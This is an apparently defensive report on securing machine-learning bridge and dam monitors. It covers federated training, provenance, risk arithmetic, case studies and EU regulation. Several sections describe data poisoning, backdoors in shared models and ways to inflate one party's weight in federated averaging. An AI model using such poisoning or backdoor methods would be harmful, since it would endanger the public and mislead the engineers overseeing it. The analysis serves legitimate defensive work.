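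A careful owner would require two approvals for a new version of the model, one from an engineer who knows the structure and one from somebody outside the supplier. Both approvers need to see which recordings and labels went in, who supplied them, which code and settings the developer used, and how the new version did on old test cases. This record of a model's origin and changes is called its provenance. Laflamme and colleagues want predictions to be traceable so that people can find the cause of an error and assess liability. Provenance would also help an investigator decide whether an attack caused the error.

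Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations either set up a dedicated team to attack their own models before using them in critical systems or rely on a certification body. A county with one bridge engineer can't staff such a team. If it bought the monitor from a contractor who had bought the software elsewhere, it may not know which firm trained its model. A state road agency could hold the signed models, keys and test recordings for many small owners, and could also provide the second approval. This would make the agency a more attractive target, so it would need its own offline copies.

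### One model for several structures

Owners can make up for scarce data by learning from similar structures, an approach called population-based structural health monitoring. Yu, Shan and Sun (2025), in *Population-based structural health monitoring of bridges*, report that similarity in mechanical behaviour and in the data can indicate whether knowledge from one bridge will transfer to another. Neither measure checks whether data have been tampered with, so corrupted data from a very similar bridge could pass both. They might also do more harm than corrupted data from a dissimilar one, because the other bridges' models would rely on them more.

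West Virginia plans to extend its monitoring to six more bridges of various types. If an owner used one model for seven bridges, a backdoor in it could affect all seven. *BadNets* showed that a backdoor in an image classifier can survive when the model is adapted to a new task, so adapting the shared model to each bridge might not remove the backdoor. Nobody appears to have tested this on a population of bridges.

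#### Training without sharing recordings

Laflamme and colleagues suggest federated learning for owners who don't want to share their data. Each owner trains a copy of the model on its own recordings and sends only the resulting weights to a coordinator. The standard method, FedAvg, averages them:

$$w=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}\,w_k$$

where $w_k$ are the weights from owner $k$, $n_k$ is the number of examples that owner used, and $N$ is the total. The coordinator sends the average back and the process repeats.

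This protects the owners' privacy but prevents the coordinator from inspecting the recordings or labels. The coordinator may also have to rely on the example count $n_k$ that each owner reports. If ten owners have 1,000 examples each, every owner has a 10% share of the average. If one claims 9,000, its share rises to half. A cap on each share limits this, but it can also underweight an owner who really does have more data.

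Most work on federated learning for structural health monitoring is still research. *Federated learning for remote IoT over LPWAN* (2026) lists studies on groups of structures, navigation lock gates and gantry cranes, and notes that they assume a perfect communication link. *FedAvg-Based CTMC Hazard Model for Federated Bridge Deterioration Assessment* (2026) proposes a shared statistical model for municipalities and highway agencies, and calls such collaboration largely under-explored.

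Real radio links lose data, and *Federated learning for remote IoT over LPWAN* points out that these losses affect the model's accuracy. An attacker who blocked one owner's updates could reduce the influence of that owner's bridge on the model, and the blocking might look like bad reception. This attack is hypothetical, but a coordinator could watch for it by counting missing updates from each owner.

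Grouping similar structures could improve accuracy but give each owner more influence. *Hierarchical Federated Learning with Dynamic Clustering and Adaptive Regularization* (2026) argues for groups because bridges fall into distinct categories, such as suspension and truss bridges. Splitting twenty equal owners into groups of five raises each owner's share from 5% to 20%. A coordinator could use the median of the updates instead of the mean, but three dishonest owners in a group of five could still control the median.

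Experiments in other fields have tested poisoning of federated training. *Federated Learning Under Attack* (2024) used data from computer networks. Falsifying 1% of the labels reduced accuracy to about 4%, which anybody would notice. Altering the input features in 1% of the data left accuracy at about 96%, with a similar attack success rate. The first result is surprising for so few wrong labels and may owe a lot to the experimental set-up. The second is more worrying for a coordinator who checks only accuracy. Limiting the size of updates would not stop a backdoor like the one in the aircraft-engine experiment either.

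A coordinator can store each owner's updates separately and retrain the model without one owner's updates to see what changes. But some privacy methods hide individual updates even from the coordinator, so the owners have to decide how much privacy to give up for this check. An unusual update may reflect real damage to a structure rather than an attack, so the coordinator should ask the owner before discarding it.

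### Real incidents

A limited search found no confirmed attack on a structural monitoring model outside an experiment, but this is only weak evidence of safety. Laflamme and colleagues say that very few AI methods are in use for structural monitoring, so attackers have had few targets. Also, an owner who doesn't keep recordings and old versions of a model might never discover that somebody had altered it.

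Attackers have reached other infrastructure, including the US water utilities in MITRE's catalogue of conventional cyberattacks, but that entry is not evidence that anyone altered a model. MITRE also rates AI supply-chain compromise as "realized", but this does not mean that every compromised package led to an altered model.

An intrusion can also do harm without altering a model or damaging a structure. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2026) describes the 2021 cyberattack on a US fuel pipeline, which then closed for five days. Many petrol stations ran out of fuel, and Georgia declared a state of emergency. ASCE does not mention any altered model. For a bridge owner, the nearest equivalent might be a monitoring system that goes offline during a flood.

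Georgia has since begun to study the security of its highway systems. *Silicon Meets Asphalt* (Toon, 2026) describes a nine-month project that Georgia Tech researchers started with the state's transport department in December 2025. The project covers cameras, roadside devices, the controllers that raise and lower gates on reversible lanes, and connections to city and county systems. The researchers observe a controller's behavior by running it alongside a digital twin, a simulation of the network and its traffic. They are also evaluating machine learning that would flag irregular data as a possible attack. They planned to finish this initial work with a report in September 2026.

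The project doesn't cover structural health monitoring, and Toon reports no attack or altered model. The connections to city and county systems would also matter for a bridge monitor, because a well-protected state network may receive data from a town with no security staff. The proposed attack detector would also have its own training pipeline, which an intruder already in the network could corrupt.

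## From a deceived model to an unsafe structure

Without a confirmed attack to learn from, the claim that a deceived monitoring model would endanger the public rests on an argument with five premises:

1. The model's output affects a decision about inspection, traffic or repair.
2. An attacker can change that output for as long as it matters.
3. Other sensors, engineers and inspectors don't correct the error.
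4. Damage becomes critical before they do.
5. Somebody has a reason to choose this route over simpler sabotage.

The experiments on the Los Alamos frame and the metal plate support the claim that an attacker with enough access can change a model's answers. Hiding damage on a bridge is harder, because the attacker has to keep changing the answers until the damage is critical, which may take months.

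### How often monitoring changes a decision

The argument's first step is weak because owners have seldom acted on monitoring data. Webb, Vardanega and Middleton, in *Categories of SHM Deployments*, surveyed the literature published up to 2014 and found very few systems that had clearly given a bridge's owner significant value. Most deployments were meant to show that a new sensor worked. Only eight of the 30 deployments in their table include a threshold check or an attempt to detect damage, the two uses they rate as immediately valuable to an owner.

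A correct and useful reading may not lead to any action. While contractors were widening the Penang Bridge in Malaysia, surveyors recorded settlement of the existing structure, but nobody acted on it, and some of the damage that followed needed repair. Falsifying those readings would not have changed the outcome.

Later evidence mostly supports this. Cawley (2018), in *Structural health monitoring*, found relatively few routine industrial applications after more than four decades of research. Krasnok (2026), who develops sensors, writes in *Quantum sensors could spot hidden damage in the thousands of US bridges* that they cannot replace human inspectors.

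The best evidence on the other side is *Sensorteknologi for kontinuerlig bruovervåking* (Fenerci, Demirlioglu and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Norwegian Public Roads Administration that describes ten bridges where monitoring informed the owner's decisions. Fenerci and colleagues chose the ten from 20 candidates partly because the monitoring had succeeded, so the report doesn't show how common such cases are. They also found that inspectors still had to confirm a problem before the owner decided on repairs, and they found no monitor connected to the owner's bridge-management software.

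### What inspectors can catch in time

Current US rules set a default interval of 24 months between routine bridge inspections (Federal Register, 2022), which the US Army Corps of Engineers restates in a bulletin for its own bridges (USACE, 2026). Inspections may take place up to three months late. Agencies may also set shorter or longer intervals according to risk (Hartmann, 2022). In Texas, for example, the interval is 48 months for qualifying concrete culverts and span bridges, and shorter where a bridge's condition warrants it (TxDOT, *Routine Inspections*).

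Whether inspectors come in time depends on how fast the damage grows. Suppose that damage takes $T$ months to go from visible to critical, that it can start at any time, and that inspectors come every $I$ months. If $T$ is shorter than $I$, the chance that no inspection falls in the gap is

$$1-\frac{T}{I}$$

| Time from visible to critical | Inspected every 12 months | Every 24 months | Every 48 months |
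|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 0% | 25% | 63% |
| 6 months | 50% | 75% | 88% |
| 2 days | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.9% |

Inspectors will usually have a chance to see slow corrosion whatever the monitor reports, but inspections offer almost no protection against damage that develops in days, so a deceived monitor could matter a great deal in those cases.

The table also assumes that inspectors notice all visible damage. Webb and colleagues cite studies that found visual inspection unreliable and highly dependent on the inspector, although they expect it to remain bridge managers' main method however sophisticated sensors become. Inspectors are therefore less likely to catch damage that a deceived model misses than the inspection rules suggest.

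### Weakened bridges that stay open

The objection overlooks bridges that owners know are weak but may keep open while monitoring them with instruments. The monitoring system matters much more for these bridges than for the average one. The same reasoning applies to a leaking dam or an unstable slope above a road, but the three cases here are all bridges.

#### Stavå Bridge, Norway

Stavå Bridge was a concrete arch bridge, built in 1942, on the main road between northern and southern Norway. *Asset management, condition monitoring and Digital Twins* (Hagen and Andersen, 2024) reports that the road authority chose the bridge for monitoring because it suspected that a failure could develop fast. An inspection in 2016 had found a major crack in one of the two main girders. In November 2018, the first sensors recorded vertical accelerations above 0.5 g as a column of heavy vehicles, probably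 military transports, crossed the bridge. Inspectors then found three more cracks. The authority kept the bridge open and installed many more sensors in 2019.

The alarm averaged the size of the acceleration over each second and compared it with a fixed limit of 0.25 m/s². It normally went off about once a day, often because of heavy lorries or excavators. On 7 April 2021 the alerts became more frequent, and by midday on 8 April they were less than 20 minutes apart. Engineers found no technical fault in the monitoring system, and camera images confirmed that ordinary cars were now shaking the bridge as only lorries had before. The authority closed the bridge, then reopened it a few days later with strict vehicle limits while it built a replacement.

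That alarm did not use machine learning, although Hagen and Andersen later applied machine learning to the stored data. The alarm would still have been easy to deceive. If someone had halved every acceleration reading before the software compared it with the limit, the bridge would have had to shake twice as hard to set off an alert.

Other checks might not have made up for the loss. Fenerci and colleagues report that someone went to the bridge quickly after the alarms, but that engineers took three days to find the damage (missing concrete under a bearing at the south end), even with sensor data to help them.

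#### Hammersmith Flyover, London

Corrosion threatened the prestressing tendons of this 622-metre road bridge. About 300 acoustic sensors monitored the tendons for the sound of breaking wires, damage that visual inspection can hardly reveal. The findings led the owner to prop up critical spans in 2011 and close the flyover that December. It partly reopened to vehicles of up to 7.5 tonnes during emergency strengthening, and all lanes were open again by the end of May 2012.

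A private firm used an unpublished method to distinguish the sound of breaking wires from similar sounds, so it is unclear whether the method used machine learning. Fenerci and colleagues found no sign of an automatic alarm and assume that people reviewed the results. An attacker would have had to deceive those people as well as the software.

#### Vänersborg Bridge, Sweden

This steel railway bridge was more than a century old, corroded and cracked when researchers fitted it with sensors in 2021, ahead of major repairs. Its alarm does use machine learning. In *Real-Time Crack Detection in Bridges Using Monitoring and Machine Learning*, Bayane, Nyman and colleagues describe a system that sorts the recordings by type of event, extracts features from them and looks for anomalies in real time. It therefore compares a passing train with other trains, not with the bridge at rest. The comparison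 uses the Mahalanobis distance, like the detector for the KW51 railway bridge, and nothing in the published description requires a deep network.

After an alarm, an inspector found a fatigue crack in a steel member. Fenerci and colleagues think a regular inspection could easily have missed it. The owner strengthened the member and scheduled the bridge for replacement. In *Access the dataset from Vänersborg bridge*, IoTBridge dates the damage to March 2023 and says its detection led to the bridge's closure. IoTBridge sells the monitoring service, but the inspector confirmed the crack.

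#### Did the sensors keep them open?

These cases show that a monitor's output can lead to a closure, and in Vänersborg the output came from a learned model. They don't show that the owners would have closed the bridges earlier without sensors. Fenerci and colleagues say the main purpose of the monitoring at Stavå was to test sensors as a complement to inspections. The Götaälv Bridge in Gothenburg comes closer to showing that a bridge would have closed earlier without monitoring, because fibre-optic strain monitoring helped keep it safely in service until its replacement in 2021.

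Regulators may make this kind of reliance more common. After the Polcevera Viaduct in Genoa collapsed in 2018, Italy issued guidelines that require continuous monitoring of the most critical bridges. US federal regulations rely more on people, providing for special inspections to monitor known conditions. According to Hagen and Andersen, one of the Norwegian authority's open questions is whether its monitoring could itself become a target.

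### How much risk a silenced monitor adds

Let $\lambda$ be the rate at which critical damage arises between inspections, $m$ the share of cases that the monitor misses without an attack, and $s$ the share of its remaining alarms that an attacker suppresses. The rate of missed critical damage is then

$$R=\lambda\,[\,m+(1-m)\,s\,]$$

Suppose that critical damage arises once in 1,000 years of service and that the monitor misses a tenth of such cases. Without an attack, $R$ is $0.001\times 0.1$, or 1 in 10,000 a year. If the attacker suppresses every alarm, $R$ rises to 1 in 1,000. The table adds a badly weakened bridge where critical damage arises once in 20 years. These rates are invented to show how the risk changes.

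| Bridge | No attack | Half the alarms suppressed | All alarms suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (damage once in 1,000 years) | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Weakened (damage once in 20 years) | 1 in 200 a year | 1 in 36 | 1 in 20 |

Full suppression multiplies the risk by $1/m$, so it raises the risk more when the monitor is better. The factor is ten in this example, but only two for a monitor that already misses half of all cases.

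With every alarm suppressed, the ordinary bridge is no riskier than it would be without a monitor, and most bridges have none. The attack makes it more dangerous than that only if the owner relies on the monitor, for instance by inspecting less often. In their ten cases, Fenerci and colleagues saw no bridge whose owner had adjusted inspection intervals to the monitoring. Without a monitor, the owner of the weakened bridge might have closed it or banned lorries. If the owner kept full traffic on it because a risk of 1 in 200 seemed acceptable, the attack exposes drivers to a risk of 1 in 20 instead.

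Missed damage does not always lead to collapse. A lorry heavy enough to cause a collapse may never cross, or a driver may first report a dip in the road. If one missed case in ten ended in collapse, every figure in the table would fall by a factor of ten.

The last column also assumes that the attack is always running. A more realistic calculation replaces $s$ with the chance that an attack is hiding the alarms when damage becomes critical. If that chance is 1%, the ordinary bridge's risk rises only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 9,200. If it is 10%, the risk nearly doubles, to about 1 in 5,300. The added risk therefore depends mainly on whether attacks tend to coincide with damage.

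### Waiting for damage, or hiding it

Someone who wants a bridge to fall has little reason to attack its monitor. Deceiving the model doesn't weaken the steel, so the attacker would have to wait for damage to appear on its own, which takes an average of 1,000 years on the ordinary bridge and 20 on the weakened one. Physical sabotage would be quicker and wouldn't depend on luck. Deceiving the monitor as well would add little, because a monitor gives little warning of sudden destruction.

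By contrast, some attackers would already know about the damage, such as a contractor hiding a bad weld or an owner who wants to postpone a lorry ban. They would attack while the damage is present. They probably want a delay, not a collapse, and may believe that the structure will hold in the meantime. Sabotage would not give them that delay, so they would still need to deceive the model.

This makes the fifth premise plausible for insiders, although in the toll-bridge example only the supplier's employee clearly needed to understand machine learning. A learned model adds the most danger when the insider can't change the threshold or the report but can influence the training data, or when an auditor checks everything except the model.

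### The harm done by false alarms

A false-alarm attack depends on far fewer conditions than an attack that hides damage. The attacker doesn't have to wait for damage to occur or keep up the deception for months, and the harm begins as soon as someone closes a lane or sends out inspectors.

Closing a main road is expensive. The Norwegian authority studied two bridge incidents, one at Stavå and one at Badderen in the far north, where the detour through Finland was more than 600 kilometres long. Hagen and Andersen report that earlier action could have saved more than €10 million in each case, counting the costs to road users and society. A false alarm would usually cause a shorter closure, since there is nothing to repair, but inspectors need time to establish that. Inspecting Stavå by hand also disrupted traffic, because it required traffic control and single-lane crossing.

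There is little field evidence on false-positive rates. The clearest figure is Stavå's one alert a day, but the sensors there had measured real shaking, so the alerts were false only as signs of new damage. The detector tested on KW51's records would have raised a false alarm about every two days. Fenerci and colleagues report that the system at Vänersborg proved robust against false alarms when sensors failed, but they don't give a rate.

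At one alert a day, each alert is nearly worthless on its own. If the weakened bridge in the table had Stavå's alert rate, it would produce 365 ordinary alerts a year and a real one about every 22 years, so roughly one alert in 8,100 would be real. The closing rule described earlier has a break-even failure probability of 1 in 1,000, so a single alert wouldn't justify closing the bridge even if every real case ended in collapse.

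At Stavå, the useful signal was the sudden change in how often alerts came. If alerts arrive independently at an average of one a day, the chance of the next one following within 20 minutes is about 1.4%, and the chance of three such gaps in a row is about three in a million. Lorries travel in convoys, so the true chance is higher, but still low enough to get an engineer's attention.

An attacker could spoil that signal by adding false alerts beforehand. After several weeks with an alert every 20 minutes and nothing wrong at the bridge, an operator might well have taken the alerts of April 2021 for more false alarms. Ignoring a real alarm has the same effect on safety as suppressing it, so the formula for $R$ still applies, with $s$ as the share of real alarms that operators ignore. If false alarms led operators to ignore half of the real ones, the ordinary bridge's risk would rise from 1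 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,800 a year.

Operators may also respond by raising the threshold. Fenerci and colleagues advise setting thresholds high enough to avoid unnecessary visits to the bridge, which is sensible when the false alarms are accidental. If someone is causing them deliberately, a higher threshold helps the attacker by making the monitor less sensitive. Before changing it, an operator should find out what set off the alerts, for instance by comparing them with camera images, as the engineers at Stavå did.

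Another remedy is to smooth out brief disturbances. Software that takes the median of the last 25 hourly scores won't raise an alarm until 13 of them are high, so a short burst of false readings has no effect. This also delays a real alarm by about half a day, which can matter, because at Stavå the alerts went from one a day to one every 20 minutes in less than two days.

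## What law and security guidance require

Owners do not have to adopt most of the defences described so far unless a law or contract requires them. EU regulations bind companies directly, while EU directives bind them through each member state's national laws. Technical standards are voluntary until a law or contract refers to them, and guidance from government agencies is usually advisory.

The 2024 EU AI Act comes closest to requiring protection for a deep-learning monitor, because it names data poisoning and adversarial inputs. Its requirements on these attacks apply only to AI systems the Act classifies as high-risk, and it is far from clear that a bridge or dam monitor is one.

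### When a monitor counts as a safety component

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. In the copy published by SpringLex (2024), the entry on critical infrastructure covers AI systems meant as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The entry does not include railways, or dams used only for flood control, which supply none of these utilities.

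In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* rewrote the Act's definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, determines the intended purpose. Systems used solely for purposes such as convenience or performance optimisation don't qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety, so a supplier can't avoid the rules just by calling an alarm a convenience feature.

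Recital 55, an explanatory passage in the Act that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, adds that safety components directly protect the infrastructure or people but "are not necessary in order for the system to function". A monitor can therefore qualify as a safety component even though the bridge would carry traffic without it.

The Commission published draft guidance on high-risk classification in May 2026. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the draft classifies an infrastructure AI system as high-risk only if its operator is a "critical entity" that a member state has designated under the Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive. The same model could then be high-risk on one company's bridge but not on another's. This condition is open to challenge because the Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from the CER Directive,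 which defines it by whether an asset is necessary for an essential service, not by whether a member state has designated the operator. The Commission notes in the volume on general principles, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft also predates the amendment by seven weeks, so a final version may differ.

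#### An advisory dashboard

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, puts predictive maintenance of roads outside the high-risk category, on the grounds that the infrastructure can function without the system, which is only one of several precautions. This example could cover a model that scores a road bridge's vibrations every hour and helps engineers plan maintenance.

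Half of that reasoning is weak, because under recital 55 every safety component is something the infrastructure can function without. The remaining question is whether the other precautions are enough. They usually are on an ordinary bridge with regular inspections, but the same dashboard could be a safety component on a weakened bridge that stays open because engineers trust the readings. According to McCann FitzGerald's summary, the draft's list of safety functions includes detecting maintenance needs that may directly compromise the structure if not addressed, which supports this reading.

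The supplier may have sold the dashboard only for planning maintenance. Under Article 25, an owner who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The 2026 amendment requires the original supplier to help by disclosing known limitations and failure modes and by giving access for testing, unless the supplier has clearly specified that the system must not be turned into a high-risk one. An owner who may later rely on a dashboard to keep a weak bridge open should check for that clause before buying.

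#### An alarm that closes a road

An alarm that lowers a barrier when the damage score gets too high is much more likely to count as a safety component. The European Commission's closest example is a system that recognises heavy objects on vulnerable bridges. That system is high-risk because it helps prevent a collapse, and the Commission compares it to an emergency button. A damage alarm has the same purpose, so it would probably be high-risk if its operator is a critical entity.

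The classification is less clear if the alarm only alerts an engineer, who then decides whether to close the road. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement does not by itself change a system's classification. A supplier also cannot avoid the rules by splitting the detector and the alarm into separate modules, because the draft treats systems that jointly influence a decision as one. But the Commission's electricity examples could support either classification. A system that warns a control centre of a coming outage is not high-risk, while one that detects anomalies to support decisions about shutting down the grid is.

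The Commission's reason for excluding the outage warning is also incomplete. It argues that a wrong warning doesn't cause an outage. That is true of a false positive, but the Commission doesn't consider false negatives, where the engineer relies on the system for a warning and doesn't get one.

#### A dam alarm

An alarm that warns people downstream to evacuate clearly has a safety purpose, but Annex III covers only certain sectors. If the dam stores drinking water or generates electricity, a lawyer can argue that its alarm is a safety component in supplying them. The Commission's examples include water-pressure sensors and systems that guard electricity sites, but no dams. The alarm on a dam built only for flood control seems to fall outside Annex III, however many people live below it, unless the dam also protects a road. The Commission accepts a system that links water levels to the operation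 of locks for road traffic during floods.

The Act would not clearly apply to any of the three weakened bridges whose monitoring led to a closure. The alarm at Stavå compared readings with a fixed limit, which is probably too simple to count as AI. Hammersmith Flyover is in the UK, and Vänersborg is a railway bridge, although separate product rules for rail might apply to it. The classification is therefore of little use for identifying which alarms an attacker could exploit.

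### What Article 15 asks of a high-risk monitor

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their outputs or performance by exploiting their weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to manipulation of training data or pre-trained components, and to inputs designed to make the model err. The article doesn't use the word "backdoor", but attackers usually plant one by manipulating training data or pre-trained components. The 2026 amendment left Article 15 unchanged.

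The article also requires developers of systems that keep learning in use to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A detector that retrains on every reading that raised no alarm has this kind of feedback loop, because its own decisions determine which readings it trains on next.

Article 15 doesn't specify how much resistance to attack is enough. Against one attack, even the best defence that Yang and colleagues tested on their model bridge failed about three times in four. A provider could argue that no better method was available, and a regulator could reply that a monitor this vulnerable shouldn't be on sale. Technical standards are supposed to settle such questions, but they have been delayed, and the European Parliament and Council of the European Union give that delay as one reason for postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems.

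The phrase "unauthorised third parties" describes an intruder much better than an insider. A toll company that raises its own alarm threshold is authorised to do so, and a developer who plants a backdoor may work for the provider. The duty to guard against poisoned training data isn't expressly limited to outsiders, so it could cover a dishonest employee.

For critical infrastructure, the provider assesses its own compliance. Notified bodies are independent firms that check some high-risk systems, but the amendment's list of codes for them includes only biometric systems from Annex III. The provider therefore does not need an outside expert to search a bridge monitor for backdoors before it goes on sale. The provider must have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a model, tool or component for the system, specifying the information and technical access they will give. Suppliers who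 release components publicly under a free and open-source licence are exempt, so developers who build on public code are not guaranteed that information or access.

#### When the duties begin

The amended Article 113 applies these requirements to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. A system already in use on that date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

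A private toll company could therefore install a monitor in November 2027 and run it for decades without meeting Article 15. It is unclear whether retraining the model on a new baseline would count as a significant change in design. If it did, an owner might delay necessary retraining, for instance after a major repair to the bridge.

### What NIS2 and CER add for operators

The AI Act puts most of its duties on the provider, while two EU directives from 2022, NIS2 and CER, put duties on the operator, whether or not it uses AI. NIS2 covers the security of networks and information systems, and CER covers other threats to essential services, including physical ones.

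NIS2 lists the kinds of operator it covers, including railway infrastructure managers, electricity producers, drinking-water suppliers and road authorities that control traffic. A private company that owns a toll bridge doesn't clearly fit any of these. Small firms are mostly exempt, but NIS2 covers any critical entity under CER, whatever its size.

The operators it covers must manage the risks to their systems. The required measures include access control, backups, incident handling, encryption policies and attention to the weaknesses of each direct supplier. Management has to approve the measures and can be liable for breaches. The list doesn't mention trained models, but a model file and its training recordings are data in an information system, so operators must protect them too. None of the listed measures would establish whether the recordings were accurate to begin with.

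After a significant incident, the operator has to send a warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. These deadlines suit an attack that floods a monitor with false alarms and closes a main road. But an attack that hides damage may go unnoticed for years, and the deadlines don't start until the operator notices it.

The CER Directive gave member states until 17 July 2026 to identify their critical entities. Once notified, each entity has nine months to assess its risks and ten months to put protective measures in place. The measures cover physical access to sites and the security of staff, including outside contractors. For a bridge monitor, that could mean a lock on the sensor cabinet and background checks on the people who hold the key. Such measures help against vandals, but most of them would not stop a repair contractor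 who is allowed on the deck.

### Voluntary standards

IEC 62443 is a series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems. It calls for grouping parts of a system with similar security needs into zones and controlling the links between zones. A bridge owner might put the sensors and recorder in one zone, the cloud platform in another and the barrier controls in a third, so that a stolen cloud password doesn't give access to the barrier controls. The series defines four security levels according to the attacker's skill, resources and motivation. Other standards in the series cover the owner's security programme, the work of service providers and how suppliers develop their products.

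Its technical requirements fall into seven groups: identifying users, controlling what they may do, system integrity, confidentiality, restricted data flow, response to events and availability. These would stop many of the routes into a training pipeline, but they don't test the model itself. A system could authenticate every user, log every action and encrypt every file while running a model that gives wrong results on adversarial inputs. An engineer with the right permissions could also follow all of these rules and still record a baseline after a crack has opened.

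ETSI, a European standards body, deals with the model more directly in its technical specification TS 104 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems from design to disposal. ETSI has since turned the specification into a European Standard, EN 304 223. Developers are to document where training data came from, publish digital fingerprints of the models they release and test a major update as if it were a new model. Operators are to watch their logs for signs of drift or poisoning. These requirements cover several weak points in a bridge monitor's training pipeline, but they apply to AI in general and set no limit on how much damage a monitor may miss.

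EN 304 223 is also voluntary. A provider that follows a standard is presumed to meet the matching part of the AI Act only if the Commission has listed that standard for this purpose in the EU's Official Journal.

#### Rules for bridges and dams

Some standards engineers use for vibration tests are too old to cover deep learning. ISO 14963, the international guidelines for dynamic tests on bridges, dates from 2003, and ISO 18649, on evaluating the results, dates from 2004. They can help an owner obtain sound measurements, but an attacker can alter a trained model without changing the measurements.

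Binding inspection rules give some protection that their drafters probably didn't intend, because an attacker can't change an inspector's findings by manipulating the model. An authority that lengthened the inspection interval because of good monitoring results would give up part of that protection. Italy requires continuous monitoring of its most critical bridges, which increases the need to secure the monitoring systems.

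For dams, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission runs a security programme that covers the cybersecurity of control systems at the non-federal hydropower projects it licenses. A model that only advises engineers may not count as part of a control system.

### The joint guidance on AI in operational technology

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* gives operators the most specific advice. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, from seven countries in total, issued it on 3 December 2025. Every action in it is voluntary, according to its disclaimer. A bridge monitor that controls nothing can still fall within its scope, because its definition of operational technology (OT) includes devices that detect physical changes. The guidance also gives dam operations as an example of a system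 that can harm people.

CISA and its partners first advise operators to consider whether an established technology would do the job. On a bridge like Stavå, where a fixed limit on acceleration gave a useful warning, that is a serious question. If an operator does choose AI, the guidance covers four matters that a bridge owner would have to settle:

- On data, the operator should know where its training data are stored, keep them within its control and manage who can view or change them. Data should flow out of the OT network to the AI system without giving that system a permanent way in.
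- Contracts with suppliers should require details of every AI feature, a list of software components and the place where the model is hosted. The supplier should also report any sign that the AI can give bad advice, and the operator should be able to switch AI features off.
- On human oversight, staff should learn to check the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses. They should also know how many false positives to expect for each real event.
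- As a fallback, the operator should set limits below which it returns to a system without AI, and plan how to bypass or replace the model after a failure or an attack.

The guidance also recommends adding adversarial inputs and data poisoning to the threat model, logging the AI's inputs and outputs, and testing the system with simulated attacks.

CISA and its partners recommend continuously refining models with new operating data to improve their precision. On a bridge, this can let slow damage or slow data poisoning into a novelty detector's baseline. They also recommend keeping a "known good state" to restore from, and a bridge owner should prioritize that advice by testing every retrained model against the original baseline.

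The worked example in the guidance, a model that predicts failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead, has the same gap as the Commission's outage warning. It lists only the risk that somebody replaces equipment too early, so a bridge owner who copied it would leave out the risk that the model misses damage.

The agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT rather than operational technology, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards for critical infrastructure. Certification in aviation and other safety-critical sectors addresses the safety problem in more detail.

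### The toll bridge under these rules

Suppose the toll bridge from the earlier example is in the EU, its owner is a critical entity and its monitor is high-risk. This is the most favourable case for the road authority, but the requirements would still not fully cover any of the six attackers.

| Attacker | Most relevant rule or advice | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Extortionist with a stolen password | NIS2: access control and incident handling (binding) | False readings sent before anybody notices the theft |
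| Vandal | CER: physical protection (binding) | Sensors within reach of a public riverbank |
| Employee of the supplier | AI Act, Article 15: poisoning (binding) | The supplier assesses its own model |
| Repair contractor | CER: security of outside staff (binding) | The contractor has permission to be there |
| Sensor-maintenance firm | Joint guidance: check outputs against other sensors (advice) | The same firm may calibrate those sensors too |
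| Management of the toll company | AI Act, Article 26: users of high-risk systems keep their logs for at least six months (binding) | The company holds the logs |

These rules are least suited to dealing with the last attacker, because they are mostly written for operators who want a correct answer. The road authority could use its contract to make the company's right to collect tolls conditional on giving the authority direct access to the alarms and raw recordings, and to require the company's inspectors to report to the authority first.

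## How safety-critical sectors build assurance for learned models

Even with direct access to the toll bridge's alarms and recordings, the road authority would have to decide how far to trust the monitor. Engineers in aviation, road transport, rail and nuclear power make similar decisions about other equipment and use four terms for this work.

Assurance is the work of building justified confidence in a system. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, defines development assurance as the planned, systematic actions used to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the requirements, design and implementation. Validation checks whether the written requirements are the right ones, and verification checks whether the system meets them. Certification is a formal statement by an authority or accredited body that the system satisfies the applicable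 rules.

A monitor can pass verification and still be unfit for its purpose. Suppose it meets the authority's requirement to detect any damage that lowers a natural frequency by at least 1%. If a few broken tendons could endanger the span while lowering the frequency by only 0.2%, the requirement is wrong, and only validation would reveal that.

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. It divides one main claim into smaller claims until a test result, a proof or a record can support each one. It also states its assumptions, which is useful for security because an attacker will look for a false one.

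### AMLAS, from safety requirements to deployment

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes how to build such a case for a learned component, using a six-stage process that produces 34 pieces of evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies this process to a component that detects pedestrians for an emergency brake. No comparable public case seems to exist for a bridge monitor, so the toll bridge is the example here.

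To scope the assurance work, engineers start with the hazards of the whole system and decide which safety requirements the model has to meet. They may set less demanding requirements if there is a backup that doesn't use machine learning, or if a person checks the model's output. An attacker can invalidate this reasoning by reaching both the model and the backup. Similarly, an engineer's check is not a separate safeguard if it relies on readings the attacker has falsified.

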